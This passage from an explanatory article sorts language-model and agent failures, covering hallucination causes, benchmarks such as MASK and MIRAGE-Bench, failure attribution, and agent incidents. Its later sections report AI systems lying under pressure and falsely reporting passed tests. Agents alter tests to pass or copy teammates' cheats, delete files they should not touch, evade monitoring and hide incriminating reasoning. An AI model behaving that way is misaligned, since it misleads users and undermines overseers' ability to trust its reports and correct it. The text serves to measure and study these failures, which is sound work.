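Some grid levels directly test the conflict rule, which is to trust observation over written text, by including signs or notice boards that contradict what the model has observed. Liu and colleagues report that models consistently trust the text instead, but their detailed results are more mixed. In one puzzle, tested with a true notice board and with a false one, nine of the 15 model versions made fewer mistakes with the false board. The comparison isn't exact, because the puzzle with the false board also included a correct note.

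A simpler test of conflicting sources used chess. The researchers showed models the correct board together with a standard one-line code for the position, but with two pieces swapped in the code. GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.3% with the board alone to 4.0% with the false code added, and o3's rose from 2.0% to 6.0%. GPT-4o's fell from 62.9% to 57.8%, so the false code was evidently not its main difficulty.

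## Not knowing, guessing and deceiving

Suppose someone asks a model which ocean the Java Trench is in, and it answers "the Pacific Ocean". The trench is in the Indian Ocean, so the answer is a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' definition if the reference is facts about the world. But comparing the answer with a reference doesn't explain why the model gave it. There are at least four possible causes, each with its own remedy:

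| Cause | How the model answers at other times | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Never correctly, however the question is worded | Supply the fact through search or further training |
| A guess that training rewarded | Differently each time, but rarely "I don't know" | Stop penalizing "I don't know" |
| A slip despite knowledge | Almost always correctly when the question is plain | Change the prompt, or compare several answers |
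| A statement the model has reason to disbelieve | Correctly, unless a false answer would serve some purpose | Remove the pressure, or train for honesty |

Ignorance and guessing often occur together, when a model doesn't know the answer but gives one anyway. But a model that learned "Pacific" from a faulty website is ignorant without guessing.

### Why grading rewards guesses

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper traces such answers to two stages of training.

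The first stage is pretraining on general text. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are random errors. The model sorts them by accepting any statement to which it assigns a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V| / |E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible false ones. δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of the training text, which pretraining tends to keep small. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. For such birthdays, the model can't sort better than chance, so its error rate in sorting is about ½ and its error rate in writing is close to 1. A related result covers facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text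 appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most tests discourage this. A correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025 graded answers this way.

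They propose choosing a confidence threshold, t, and telling the model how its answers will be scored. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives it as 2, which is a misprint.) The table compares expected scores:

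| Response | Right-or-wrong grading | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with 60% confidence | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Answer with 75% confidence | 0.75 | 0 |
| Answer with 90% confidence | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |

The revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea on four leading models with 4,326 short factual questions. The researchers added a check in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. When the prompt stated no penalty for wrong answers, the check reduced Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers from 71% to 61%. The published scores imply that its wrong answers fell much more, from about 28% to 9%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would still rank the more reliable version lower. When the prompt stated a 1-point penalty for wrong answers, the check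 raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55, and it helped the other three models too.

Stating the penalty didn't stop the models from guessing too often. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. A model can follow the scoring rule only if it can estimate how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold.

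Newer models still differ in how readily they guess. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (the developer's safety report on the model), Anthropic reports that the model declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5. It gives more correct answers, so it would look like an improvement on accuracy alone, but it also gives more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

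### Errors despite knowledge

In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated ignorance from slips by asking three small models each question six times. If a model never gave the right answer, they attributed its error to ignorance. If it was right all six times, they assumed it knew the answer and asked again with a different prompt. They left out the cases in between.

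The Java Trench answer comes from this study. Mistral 7B first placed the trench in the Indian Ocean, then switched to the Pacific when the prompt asked for "entirely factual and precise" answers. Across the three models and two sets of questions, that harmless request led to errors on 4% to 12% of the questions the models had answered correctly every time. When the prompt included three wrong answers to other questions, the rate rose to between 11% and 24%.

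The researchers then added an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". Depending on the model and prompt, this corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge, but only about 1% to 3% of those made from ignorance. Part of this gap arises because the researchers had selected the first group of errors from cases where a different prompt produced the right answer, so another change of prompt was likely to correct some of them. Still, a developer who can tell the two groups apart knows where rewording the prompt might help and where the model needs outside information.

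A model can also know the relevant facts and fail to combine them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which a model chooses between two candidate answers. Separate questions check whether it knows the fact that rules out the wrong candidate and the fact that fits the right one. One version of Claude passed both checks for 76% of the questions but chose the wrong candidate in 19% of those cases, and these mistakes made up 61% of all its errors. Knowing both facts did help, since these figures imply an error rate of about 40% when the model failed at least one check. But cases where it failed both checks accounted for at most 5.5% of errors. The model knew most of the facts in this test, so these shares wouldn't apply to a test about obscure birthdays.

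How many errors count as ignorance also depends on the standard for knowledge. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) calls an error a "semantic illusion" if rewording the question produces the right answer, and a "confabulation" if the error persists whatever the wording. It treats knowledge as accessible if the model answers correctly under any of the tested conditions. A lucky guess can meet this standard. A model that answers a yes-or-no question at random has a 97% chance of being right at least once in five tries, but only a 3% chance of being right all five times. Simhi and colleagues' requirement of six correct answers out of six is much harder to meet by luck.

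### Separating honesty from accuracy

A model that knows the answer may also give a false one because the situation rewards it. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending someone else to believe the statement. The benchmark has about 1,500 examples, each built around a claim with a known answer.

For each example, the model receives a pressure prompt, which describes a realistic situation where a false answer would serve some other goal, such as producing a favourable press statement. Separately, it receives the same question three times in neutral form and, for yes-or-no claims, two related questions. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief. Another language model extracts the position taken in each answer, and a program compares the positions.

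One of the sample claims is that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. It was 11.4%, so the claim is true. The table shows how the benchmark would classify four possible results:

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Is the answer under pressure true? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Honest, accurate belief |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Lie, accurate belief |
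| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Honest, inaccurate belief |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Lie, inaccurate belief |

An annotator who compared only the answers given under pressure with the facts would give the second and third rows the same label and wouldn't notice anything wrong in the fourth.

Ten prominent models lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. None of the models Ren and colleagues show was clearly honest in more than 46% of cases, because models also evaded the question or had no consistent belief. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60).

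Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. If a model's neutral answers are inconsistent, the benchmark records "no belief" and never counts its answer as a lie. A model with no stable beliefs would therefore get a perfect honesty score. Larger models give consistent answers more often, so more of their answers can be counted as lies. The correlation is still good evidence that greater knowledge doesn't by itself make a model honest.

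The benchmark also doesn't check for intent in each case, because Ren and colleagues built intent into the situations, some more convincingly than others. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes one kind of prompt in the benchmark as asking the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. The result could deceive the draft's eventual readers, but probably not the user who supplied it. An evaluator would need to specify who is being misled before calling this a lie.

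### Withholding and half-truths

The MASK benchmark covers only false statements, but people can also mislead by leaving something out. Van Deemter adapts a logical account of lying by Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2010) to define two ways of doing so. C(q) means that the speaker tells the hearer q, and B(q) means that the hearer believes q.

*Withholding information* has three conditions:

- q is true.
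- The speaker doesn't say so: not C(q).
- The hearer expects the speaker to mention q if it is true: B(q → C(q)).

In van Deemter's example, a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane that later hits the listeners. They assumed that a forecast would mention a hurricane, so they concluded that none was coming.

A *half-truth* uses a true statement, p, to suggest a false one, r. The speaker says p but not r, and the hearer believes that r follows from p, written B(p → r). For example, a man boasts of a permanent job at a company without mentioning that the company is almost bankrupt, and his listeners conclude that his job is secure.

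The agent that cancelled the wrong hotel booking also told a half-truth in this sense, because its true report would lead the user to conclude that it had cancelled the right one. But the agent may not have known about its mistake. Van Deemter's conditions cover what is true, what the speaker says and what the hearer believes, but not what the speaker believes. A forecaster whose instruments did not detect the hurricane therefore meets the same conditions as one who saw it coming and kept quiet. To count as deception rather than a mistake, the half-truth must also come from a speaker who believes that q is true in the first case, or that r is false in the second.

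OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of withholding. The model receives a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final message doesn't mention this. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. An annotator needs to know only that the tool was missing and that a user would want to be told, and doesn't have to find a false sentence in the answer.

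### How system cards divide these failures

OpenAI's card separates hallucination from deception. In the section on hallucinations, OpenAI uses conversations in which users had reported factual errors to measure how often a new model repeats the reported error or makes any other. The card covers a model's false reports about its own work under alignment, in a part about deceiving users. These include false claims to have completed an action, checked a result or used a tool. Bang and colleagues had counted a similar false claim, a chatbot's offer to send an email, as a hallucination. OpenAI would now count a coding agent's false claim about its tools towards the deception rate.

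On coding tasks chosen to provoke such reports, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI gives such reports special attention partly because they interfere with people's ability to supervise the model. That is a good reason to count them separately from wrong birthdays, and it applies whatever the cause. But the word "deception" suggests a cause that the count alone doesn't establish. An agent that wrongly reports passing all its tests might have invented the result, or it might have misread a log. (It might also have cheated to make the tests pass, in which case the report would be true.)

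Anthropic's model cards have defined honesty and hallucination differently over time. Ren and colleagues criticize the 2023 card for defining honesty tests as tests of whether a model gives accurate information, since a model can pass them simply by knowing more. A later card still puts factual questions and questions with false premises under "Honesty". According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary, the card for Claude Mythos Preview divides hallucinations into factual ones and ones about the input, and treats honesty as a group of properties: asserting only what the model believes, expressing appropriate uncertainty, and not creating false impressions.

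The Mythos 5.1 card reports honesty under pressure separately from performance on factual questions. When a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions) calls for claims the model knows to be false, Mythos 5.1 complies more often than other recent Claude models if it judges the claims fairly harmless. The card for Claude Opus 5 describes a failure that falls between guessing and deception. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Such an answer misrepresents the model's confidence even when it is correct.

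Different developers' measurements of how often models are dishonest about code aren't necessarily comparable. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed the card for Claude Fable 5, reports that 4.6% of the model's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's test uses different tasks and may use a different threshold for calling a summary dishonest rather than careless.

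### What counts as a model's belief

The main objection to sorting errors by what a model believes is that nobody can observe a belief directly, and the model may not have one. If it answers "Indian Ocean" to one prompt and "Pacific Ocean" to another, perhaps neither answer is what it believes, and each may just be the most likely continuation of its prompt.

Ren and colleagues reply that they need only a practical definition of belief. They count an answer as a belief if it stays the same across repeated and related questions when nothing pushes the model to deceive. This makes the claim testable, but it doesn't rule out slips. Simhi and colleagues found that small models changed 4% to 12% of their consistently correct answers after a harmless change of prompt, so some of the lies in the MASK results could come from the change of wording rather than the pressure. MASK's lie rates of 27%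 to 63% are much higher, but they come from different models and questions. Researchers could estimate how many contradictions are slips by adding a third prompt, as long and detailed as the pressure prompt but with no reason to lie.

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its assigned role, whether its answers had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdict of honest or lying in 83.6% of the clear cases. This supports the verdicts, though the model's account of its own answers could also be false.

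A second reply is to look inside the model. Simhi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers a model computes while processing a question. The classifiers distinguished correct answers, errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge well above chance, though not reliably, so something inside the model differs between the two kinds of error. But the classifiers were trained on labels based on the six repeated answers, so their results can't independently confirm that those labels identify knowledge, and they weren't trained to detect lies.

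When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, evaluators can check that reasoning for signs that the model knew its answer was false. This evidence may be getting weaker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. Reasoning that contains no plan to deceive is therefore weak evidence that the model was honest.

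A third reply is to record the symptom separately from the cause, so that the error count does not depend on what the model believes. An annotator can observe the symptom in the output but needs further evidence to infer the cause. Repeating the question, altering the prompt and measuring the model's internal states can all add evidence, though the inference may still be wrong.

Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests passed, but it ran none. An annotator would record the symptom as "false report of a completed check", which anyone with a record of the run can verify, and would initially record the cause as "unknown". If the agent is then asked neutrally which commands it ran, and its correct list includes no tests, the annotator could add "contradicts its own neutral answer" as evidence for deception. If a later experiment shows that such agents often confuse planned steps with completed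 ones, researchers can revise the cause without having to count the false reports again. In ordinary use, few people will run these extra checks, so the cause of most errors will stay "unknown".

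## Errors in what agents do

A summarizer's whole output is text that an annotator can read and mark for errors. An agent's run also includes actions and their results, so an annotator who checks only the text will miss some mistakes. For example, an agent can cancel the wrong hotel booking without writing a false sentence.

Agents also change the facts that annotators use to check their statements. If an agent reads "one room left" on a hotel's website and then books that room, the statement is no longer true. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that can see an object only after picking up a lamp or opening a door. Annotators therefore have to know what was true at each step.

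An agent works from its own earlier output. If it writes something false in its notes at step 2, it may rely on that note at step 40. In a team of agents, mistakes also pass between agents, because one agent's output is another's input. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues for such teams, checking each component separately can't replace checking the whole system.

### One misreading, five false reports

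Suppose a company asks an agent to tell five shops when its warehouse will reopen. The schedule lists a stock check on 12 March and the reopening on 21 March. The agent confuses the two dates, saves the wrong one in its notes, and uses those notes to write to all five shops.

| Step | What the agent does | False dates written | Agrees with the schedule? | Agrees with the note? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
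| 1 | Opens the schedule | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | Saves the note "Warehouse reopens 12 March" | 1 | No | – |
| 3–7 | Sends five reports, each with the date in the subject line and the text | 10 | No | Yes |

If the schedule is the source, every report contains an intrinsic error under both the origin and the contradiction definitions. The reopening date they give is the schedule's date for the stock check, and the schedule lists a different date for the reopening. If the note is the source, all five reports are faithful.

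The number of errors depends on what the annotator counts. An annotator who marks spans of text, as Thomson and Reiter did for basketball reports, finds 11 false dates. One who labels steps finds six faulty ones when comparing each step with the schedule, but only one when comparing each step with what the agent had just read. One who traces the false dates to their root cause finds a single misreading.

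Now suppose another agent keeps no notes. It rereads the schedule before each report and confuses the dates every time.

| What the annotator counts | Agent that keeps notes | Agent that rereads the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| False spans | 11 | 10 |
| Faulty steps, checked against the schedule | 6 | 5 |
| Faulty steps, checked against what the agent had just read | 1 | 5 |
| Root causes | 1 | 5 |

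The two agents made about the same number of errors if we count spans, but the agent that rereads the schedule made five times as many if we count root causes. A developer could have prevented all the false reports in the first run by correcting one line of the notes, while correcting one misreading in the second run would still have left four false reports.

The span count is still useful because it measures how much false information reached the shops. With 50 shops, a single misreading of the schedule would put 100 false dates in the reports. The root-cause count also depends on how far back the annotator traces the errors. If a confusing layout led to all five misreadings, the second run has one root cause too.

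### Instructions, history and observations

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, adapted the idea of hallucination to agents by naming three things that an action can be unfaithful to:

- *Task instructions*: the agent breaks a rule, pursues an irrelevant goal, or acts on a wish that the user never expressed.
- *Interaction history*: the agent repeats a completed step or ignores the result of an earlier one.
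- *Environment observations*: the agent misreads or disregards what it can currently see, for example by clicking a button that isn't there.

In one case, an agent has to send two colleagues separate messages about their passwords. It writes to Mike Chen and then tries to open a conversation with Mark Johnson, but the click doesn't work and the page stays on Mike's conversation. The agent assumes the click worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. Even if every word of the message is correct, sending it to the wrong person could cause a security breach.

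Zhang and colleagues distinguish hallucinated actions from other wrong actions. An agent might open the wrong page because it doesn't know the software, or because it has lost part of its history to a limit on input length. In both cases it has made a mistake without inventing or misperceiving anything.

That exception matters for the warehouse run. While the schedule's text remains in the agent's history, the history contains both the right date and the wrong note, so an annotator needs a conflict rule to decide which one the reports should match. If the run is so long that the schedule has dropped out, the reports agree with everything left in the history, though the shops still receive the same false date.

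The older labels, intrinsic and extrinsic, do little to distinguish one agent error from another. Zhang and colleagues describe an intrinsic hallucination as unfaithful to the input, and all three of their references are part of an agent's input. Every error they count is therefore intrinsic in that sense, whereas nearly every claim in an answer to an open question was extrinsic.

To measure how often agents make such mistakes, the researchers had to make runs repeatable. Two runs that start identically can soon diverge, so the same risky moment may never recur. The researchers ran agents in six test environments, including simulated websites, an office and software projects, and looked for moments that tended to provoke hallucinations. They saved everything the agent had received up to each of those moments and asked each model for the next action. The language model o4-mini produced further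 variations of some situations and judged the responses as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated actions for five models.

| Model | All situations | Goal can't be achieved | Page didn't change as expected | Colleague asks something the agent doesn't know | Pop-up appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 | 45.3 | 0.0 |
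| GPT-4o | 33.9 | 59.3 | 38.5 | 32.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 32.4 | 41.4 | 46.2 | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.8 | 41.2 | 26.9 | 32.8 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.0 | 45.7 | 20.5 | 37.1 | 15.0 |

Overall, the models hallucinated at 26% to 44% of the moments tested. Those moments were chosen because agents tend to go wrong there, so agents would hallucinate much less often over a whole run. The models are also now old.

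Small differences between models deserve little weight because the judge, o4-mini, was often wrong. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 76% of 160 responses. When it judged the same responses again with some randomness in its output, its verdicts matched its earlier ones only 82% to 85% of the time.

The main results are also broken down by situation, not by the three references, so a developer can't tell from them whether agents depart most often from their instructions, their history or their observations. Some cases fit more than one reference anyway. For example, sending Mark's password to Mike conflicts with what the page shows and violates the instruction to write to Mark.

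### The missing "Submit" button

Liu and colleagues categorize these errors differently. In their example, a user asks an agent to click "Submit" on a payment form whose only buttons are "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel". They count only an attempt to click the missing button as a hallucination. They classify a poor action based on correct beliefs as a planning error, and disregard for the goal as an instruction-following error.

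The same form can produce all three faults:

| What the agent does | Its belief about the page | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to click "Submit" | Wrong | Hallucination |
| Clicks "Confirm Payment" before entering the card number | Correct | Bad plan |
| Leaves the form to look for a cheaper offer | Correct | Ignored instruction |
| Enters the card number and clicks "Confirm Payment" | Correct | None, if that is what the user meant |
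| Asks the user whether to click "Confirm Payment" | Correct | None |

Separating an agent's false beliefs from its failures to follow instructions is useful because they need different remedies. A clearer description of the page might correct a false belief, but it wouldn't help an agent that sees the right button and does something else. *MIRAGE-Bench* would count that behaviour as a hallucination too, since it departs from the instructions. Two evaluators using different definitions could therefore report different hallucination rates for the same run.

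The fourth row is hard to judge because the user almost certainly had the "Confirm Payment" button in mind but didn't mention it, and clicking it spends money. An evaluator who wants agents to act only on explicit instructions would prefer the question in the last row.

An annotator can't always infer a belief from an action. If an agent clicks "Cancel" on a payment form, it may have misread the button, planned to clear the form and start again, or decided not to pay. The annotator can be sure only that the agent clicked "Cancel" and the payment didn't go through.

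### Categories built from failed runs

Other researchers developed their categories from records of failed runs. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied seven systems in which several agents work together. Six expert annotators helped analyse runs on more than 200 tasks. They used grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers read the material without a fixed list of categories, name what they see, and revise the names as they read more.

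The result, called MAST, has 14 types of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share of the failures in an early version:

| Group | What goes wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Specification issues, later renamed system design issues | The tasks and roles given to the agents, or how the system carries them out | 41.8% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Communication and coordination between agents | 36.9% |
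| Task verification | Checking the result and deciding when to stop | 21.3% |

Cemri and colleagues report a kappa of 0.88 between human annotators, higher than the 0.67 to 0.73 for intrinsic and extrinsic spans in 2020. But the annotators had revised the definitions together to resolve disagreements, so a new team might agree less. Kappa was 0.79 on systems the researchers hadn't used to develop the categories. A later version covers 1,642 runs, too many for experts to read, so a language model labelled them. Its kappa with the human annotators was 0.77.

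The labels also mix symptoms with causes. An annotator can see "step repetition" in the record, while "loss of conversation history" could explain why an agent repeated a step. A repeated step might therefore receive both labels, or only the first if nobody knows why it happened.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sorts agent errors into faults in reasoning, in planning and coordination, and in the software and tools around the model. People used this taxonomy to annotate 148 long runs from established agent tests. The researchers then asked language models to find and classify the same errors, and the best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Researchers therefore couldn't simply use a model of that generation to annotate thousands more runs.

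MAST already has the same problem as the summarization categories because it assumes a particular kind of system, in which agents share a workspace and a program that coordinates them. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their information private. Three of MAST's types, step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset, have no counterpart in that paper's taxonomy because they assume a shared process.

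Some other error types change meaning. If one agent negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, withholding the buyer's maximum price is a failure from the seller's point of view but good service from the buyer's. An annotator who knows only that one agent withheld information can't tell whether anything went wrong. The 2026 taxonomy therefore marks each of its types as shared with MAST, more acute in the new setting, changed in meaning, or new.

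Companies and developers have also published their own lists of error types. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, one has five types, another six, and a third 11. The longest has a single entry for "hallucinations", alongside infinite loops, timeouts and exhausted resources. A developer using that list could count the runs that contained a hallucination, but would need another scheme to distinguish a button the agent invented from a date it misread.

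### Locating the decisive step

To repair an agent, a developer usually needs to know both where a run went wrong and what kind of failure it was. The last visible error is often a poor guide. In the warehouse run, a shop manager might notice the wrong date in the fifth report, five steps after the agent saved that date in its notes. Agents can also fail without any visible error. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a conventional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure, while an agent may carry on and deliver a wrong result.

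*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a collection of failed runs for testing whether a program can find the agent responsible and the decisive step. It contains 184 runs from 127 systems, and its annotators also explained the reason for each failure in words. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) defines the decisive step in these runs as

t* = min y(τ)

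where τ is the run and y(τ) is the set of steps at which an incorrect action contributed to the failure. The decisive step is the earliest member of that set. For the warehouse run, y(τ) contains steps 2 to 7, so t* is 2.

*FALAT* (2026) describes an error as decisive if correcting it would recover the final outcome. Step 2 also fits this description, because correcting the note would correct all the reports. But suppose the agent also sent one report to the wrong shop. Correcting only the note would leave that report undelivered, and correcting only the address would leave the wrong date. No single correction would make the run succeed, so the run has an earliest error but no decisive one by this definition.

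The earliest error is also not always the best one to fix. If a second agent was supposed to check the notes but approved the wrong date, correcting either agent's mistake would have prevented the failure. A company might find it easier to improve the check than to prevent every misreading.

Researchers usually report two scores. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines *step accuracy* as the probability of naming exactly the right step. *Agent accuracy* requires only the right agent, not the right step. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method in 2025 identified the right agent in 53.5% of the Who&When runs but the right step in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

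Several newer methods try to reconstruct how steps depend on each other. *FALAT* uses these dependencies to narrow the search, then checks the steps around its first choice in case that choice is a plausible mistake but not the decisive one. In the warehouse run, such a method could trace the wrong date from a report back to the note, then to the schedule. *FALAT* outperformed two specialized methods on Who&When, especially at finding the exact step.

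*DeFA* (2026) also builds a graph of how a failure spread. Long runs are difficult for a model to examine at once, so DeFA gives the model one segment in detail and summaries of the others. With every language model it used, DeFA had the highest agent and step accuracy of the methods compared, both on Who&When and on the text runs of a newer collection, Who&When Pro.

The researchers also tested whether these diagnoses are useful by passing them to a system that turns lessons from past runs into instructions for later ones. The system's accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with its usual procedure. This is better evidence for a set of labels than agreement between annotators, because it shows that the labels can help improve an agent.

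An alternative is to set rules in advance that a correct run must satisfy. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes AgentRx, which has a language model write the rules, checks every step against them, and gives a judge the list of violations. A rule that every date must match the schedule would flag steps 2 to 7 of the warehouse run, and the judge would have to recognize that the last five violations followed from the first.

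Human labels for the decisive step are uncertain. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls them costly and often ambiguous, since choosing one step among hundreds may require expert knowledge of the task. A program can therefore lose points for naming a step that another expert would have accepted. *RecordRoute* (2026) allows for this by accepting several agents and several steps as correct answers for one run. If one agent wrote the wrong note and another approved it, both could count as correct. But it accepts only one type of error per run, so an evaluator would have to choose between "misread the schedule" and "failed to check the note".

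### Cheating with a correct result

The failures so far left the task undone or done wrongly, but an agent can also produce the right result in an unacceptable way. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests so that its faulty program passes.

NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term *solution contamination* for a form of cheating in which an agent solves a test task using information it wouldn't have in the real situation the test imitates. For example, an agent might copy a published solution to a programming problem. The program works, and everything the agent says about it may be true. Comparing the answer with a reference would confirm that it is correct but wouldn't detect the fault, which is how the agent obtained it.

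The safety company Gray Swan measures such behaviour in ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same test. The table shows results for eight of the 20 models.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
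|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its position relative to its neighbours is uncertain. These margins are far too small to explain the difference between the top and bottom of the table.

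The category covers quite different acts. According to Faisal, it includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report, so it reported nothing false. The agent may not have realized that the file was in use, in which case "cheating" is a misleading name for what it did. A developer would need to know how many of a model's recorded cases were of this kind before choosing a remedy.

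Cheating is hard to detect. NIST warns that its figures count what its review tool detected and aren't absolute rates for any model. Efroni points out that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds detectable opportunities to cheat into the tasks, so that a program can record whether the agent used one. This makes the count of those shortcuts more dependable, but an agent that invented a different shortcut could go undetected.

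Cheating can spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated.

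After an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect of seeing an accepted cheat also carried over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents who had earlier seen one cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had earlier seen an empty record.

These results make it harder to identify a decisive step. If an agent copies a teammate's cheat, the earliest wrong action is in the teammate's run, and an annotator who has only the copying agent's run can't find it. A model's cheating rate may also depend on what its teammates have left in the record.

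### Actions that nobody authorized

An agent may also do something its user never asked for and wouldn't have allowed. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the evaluation organisation METR has collected 44 cases of agents acting clearly against their users' intentions. It scores each case separately for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. In 25 cases the agent did both.

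An agent's actions and its reports about them need separate scores because either can be at fault without the other. An agent might openly delete files it had no permission to touch, or stay within its task and lie about the result. Annotators who look only for false statements would miss the deletion. The most serious cases can involve many agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that hundreds of OpenAI agents that should have worked in isolation had jointly attacked another company's systems.

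Such behaviour is much rarer in ordinary work than in tests designed to provoke it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresenting success in about 2% of them and of evading monitoring in about 2%. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work, which an annotator could find by comparing the claim with the record. Others added code to a project's main version without permission, and an annotator has to know what the agent was allowed to do to recognize that as a fault.

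Larger collections of complaints show how incomplete the available categories still are. For Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, a language model sorted 3,607 incidents that users had reported in public posts. The reports are unverified, and people are more likely to post about unusual behaviour than about routine mistakes, so the figures can't establish how common each fault is. One report can have several labels:

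| Label | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Overeagerness | 43.4% |
| Other misalignment | 43.1% |
| Destructive actions | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy | 9.1% |
| Unauthorized access | 6.6% |
| Reward hacking | 6.0% |

The project rates severity separately. It judged 3.4% of the incidents severe and 40.7% negligible. A developer can therefore distinguish an agent that tidied an extra file from one that erased a database, even if both were overeager. But "other misalignment" is almost as common as the most frequent named type, and a developer who reads that label knows only that a user complained about something the other categories don't cover.

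## Designing failure categories that last

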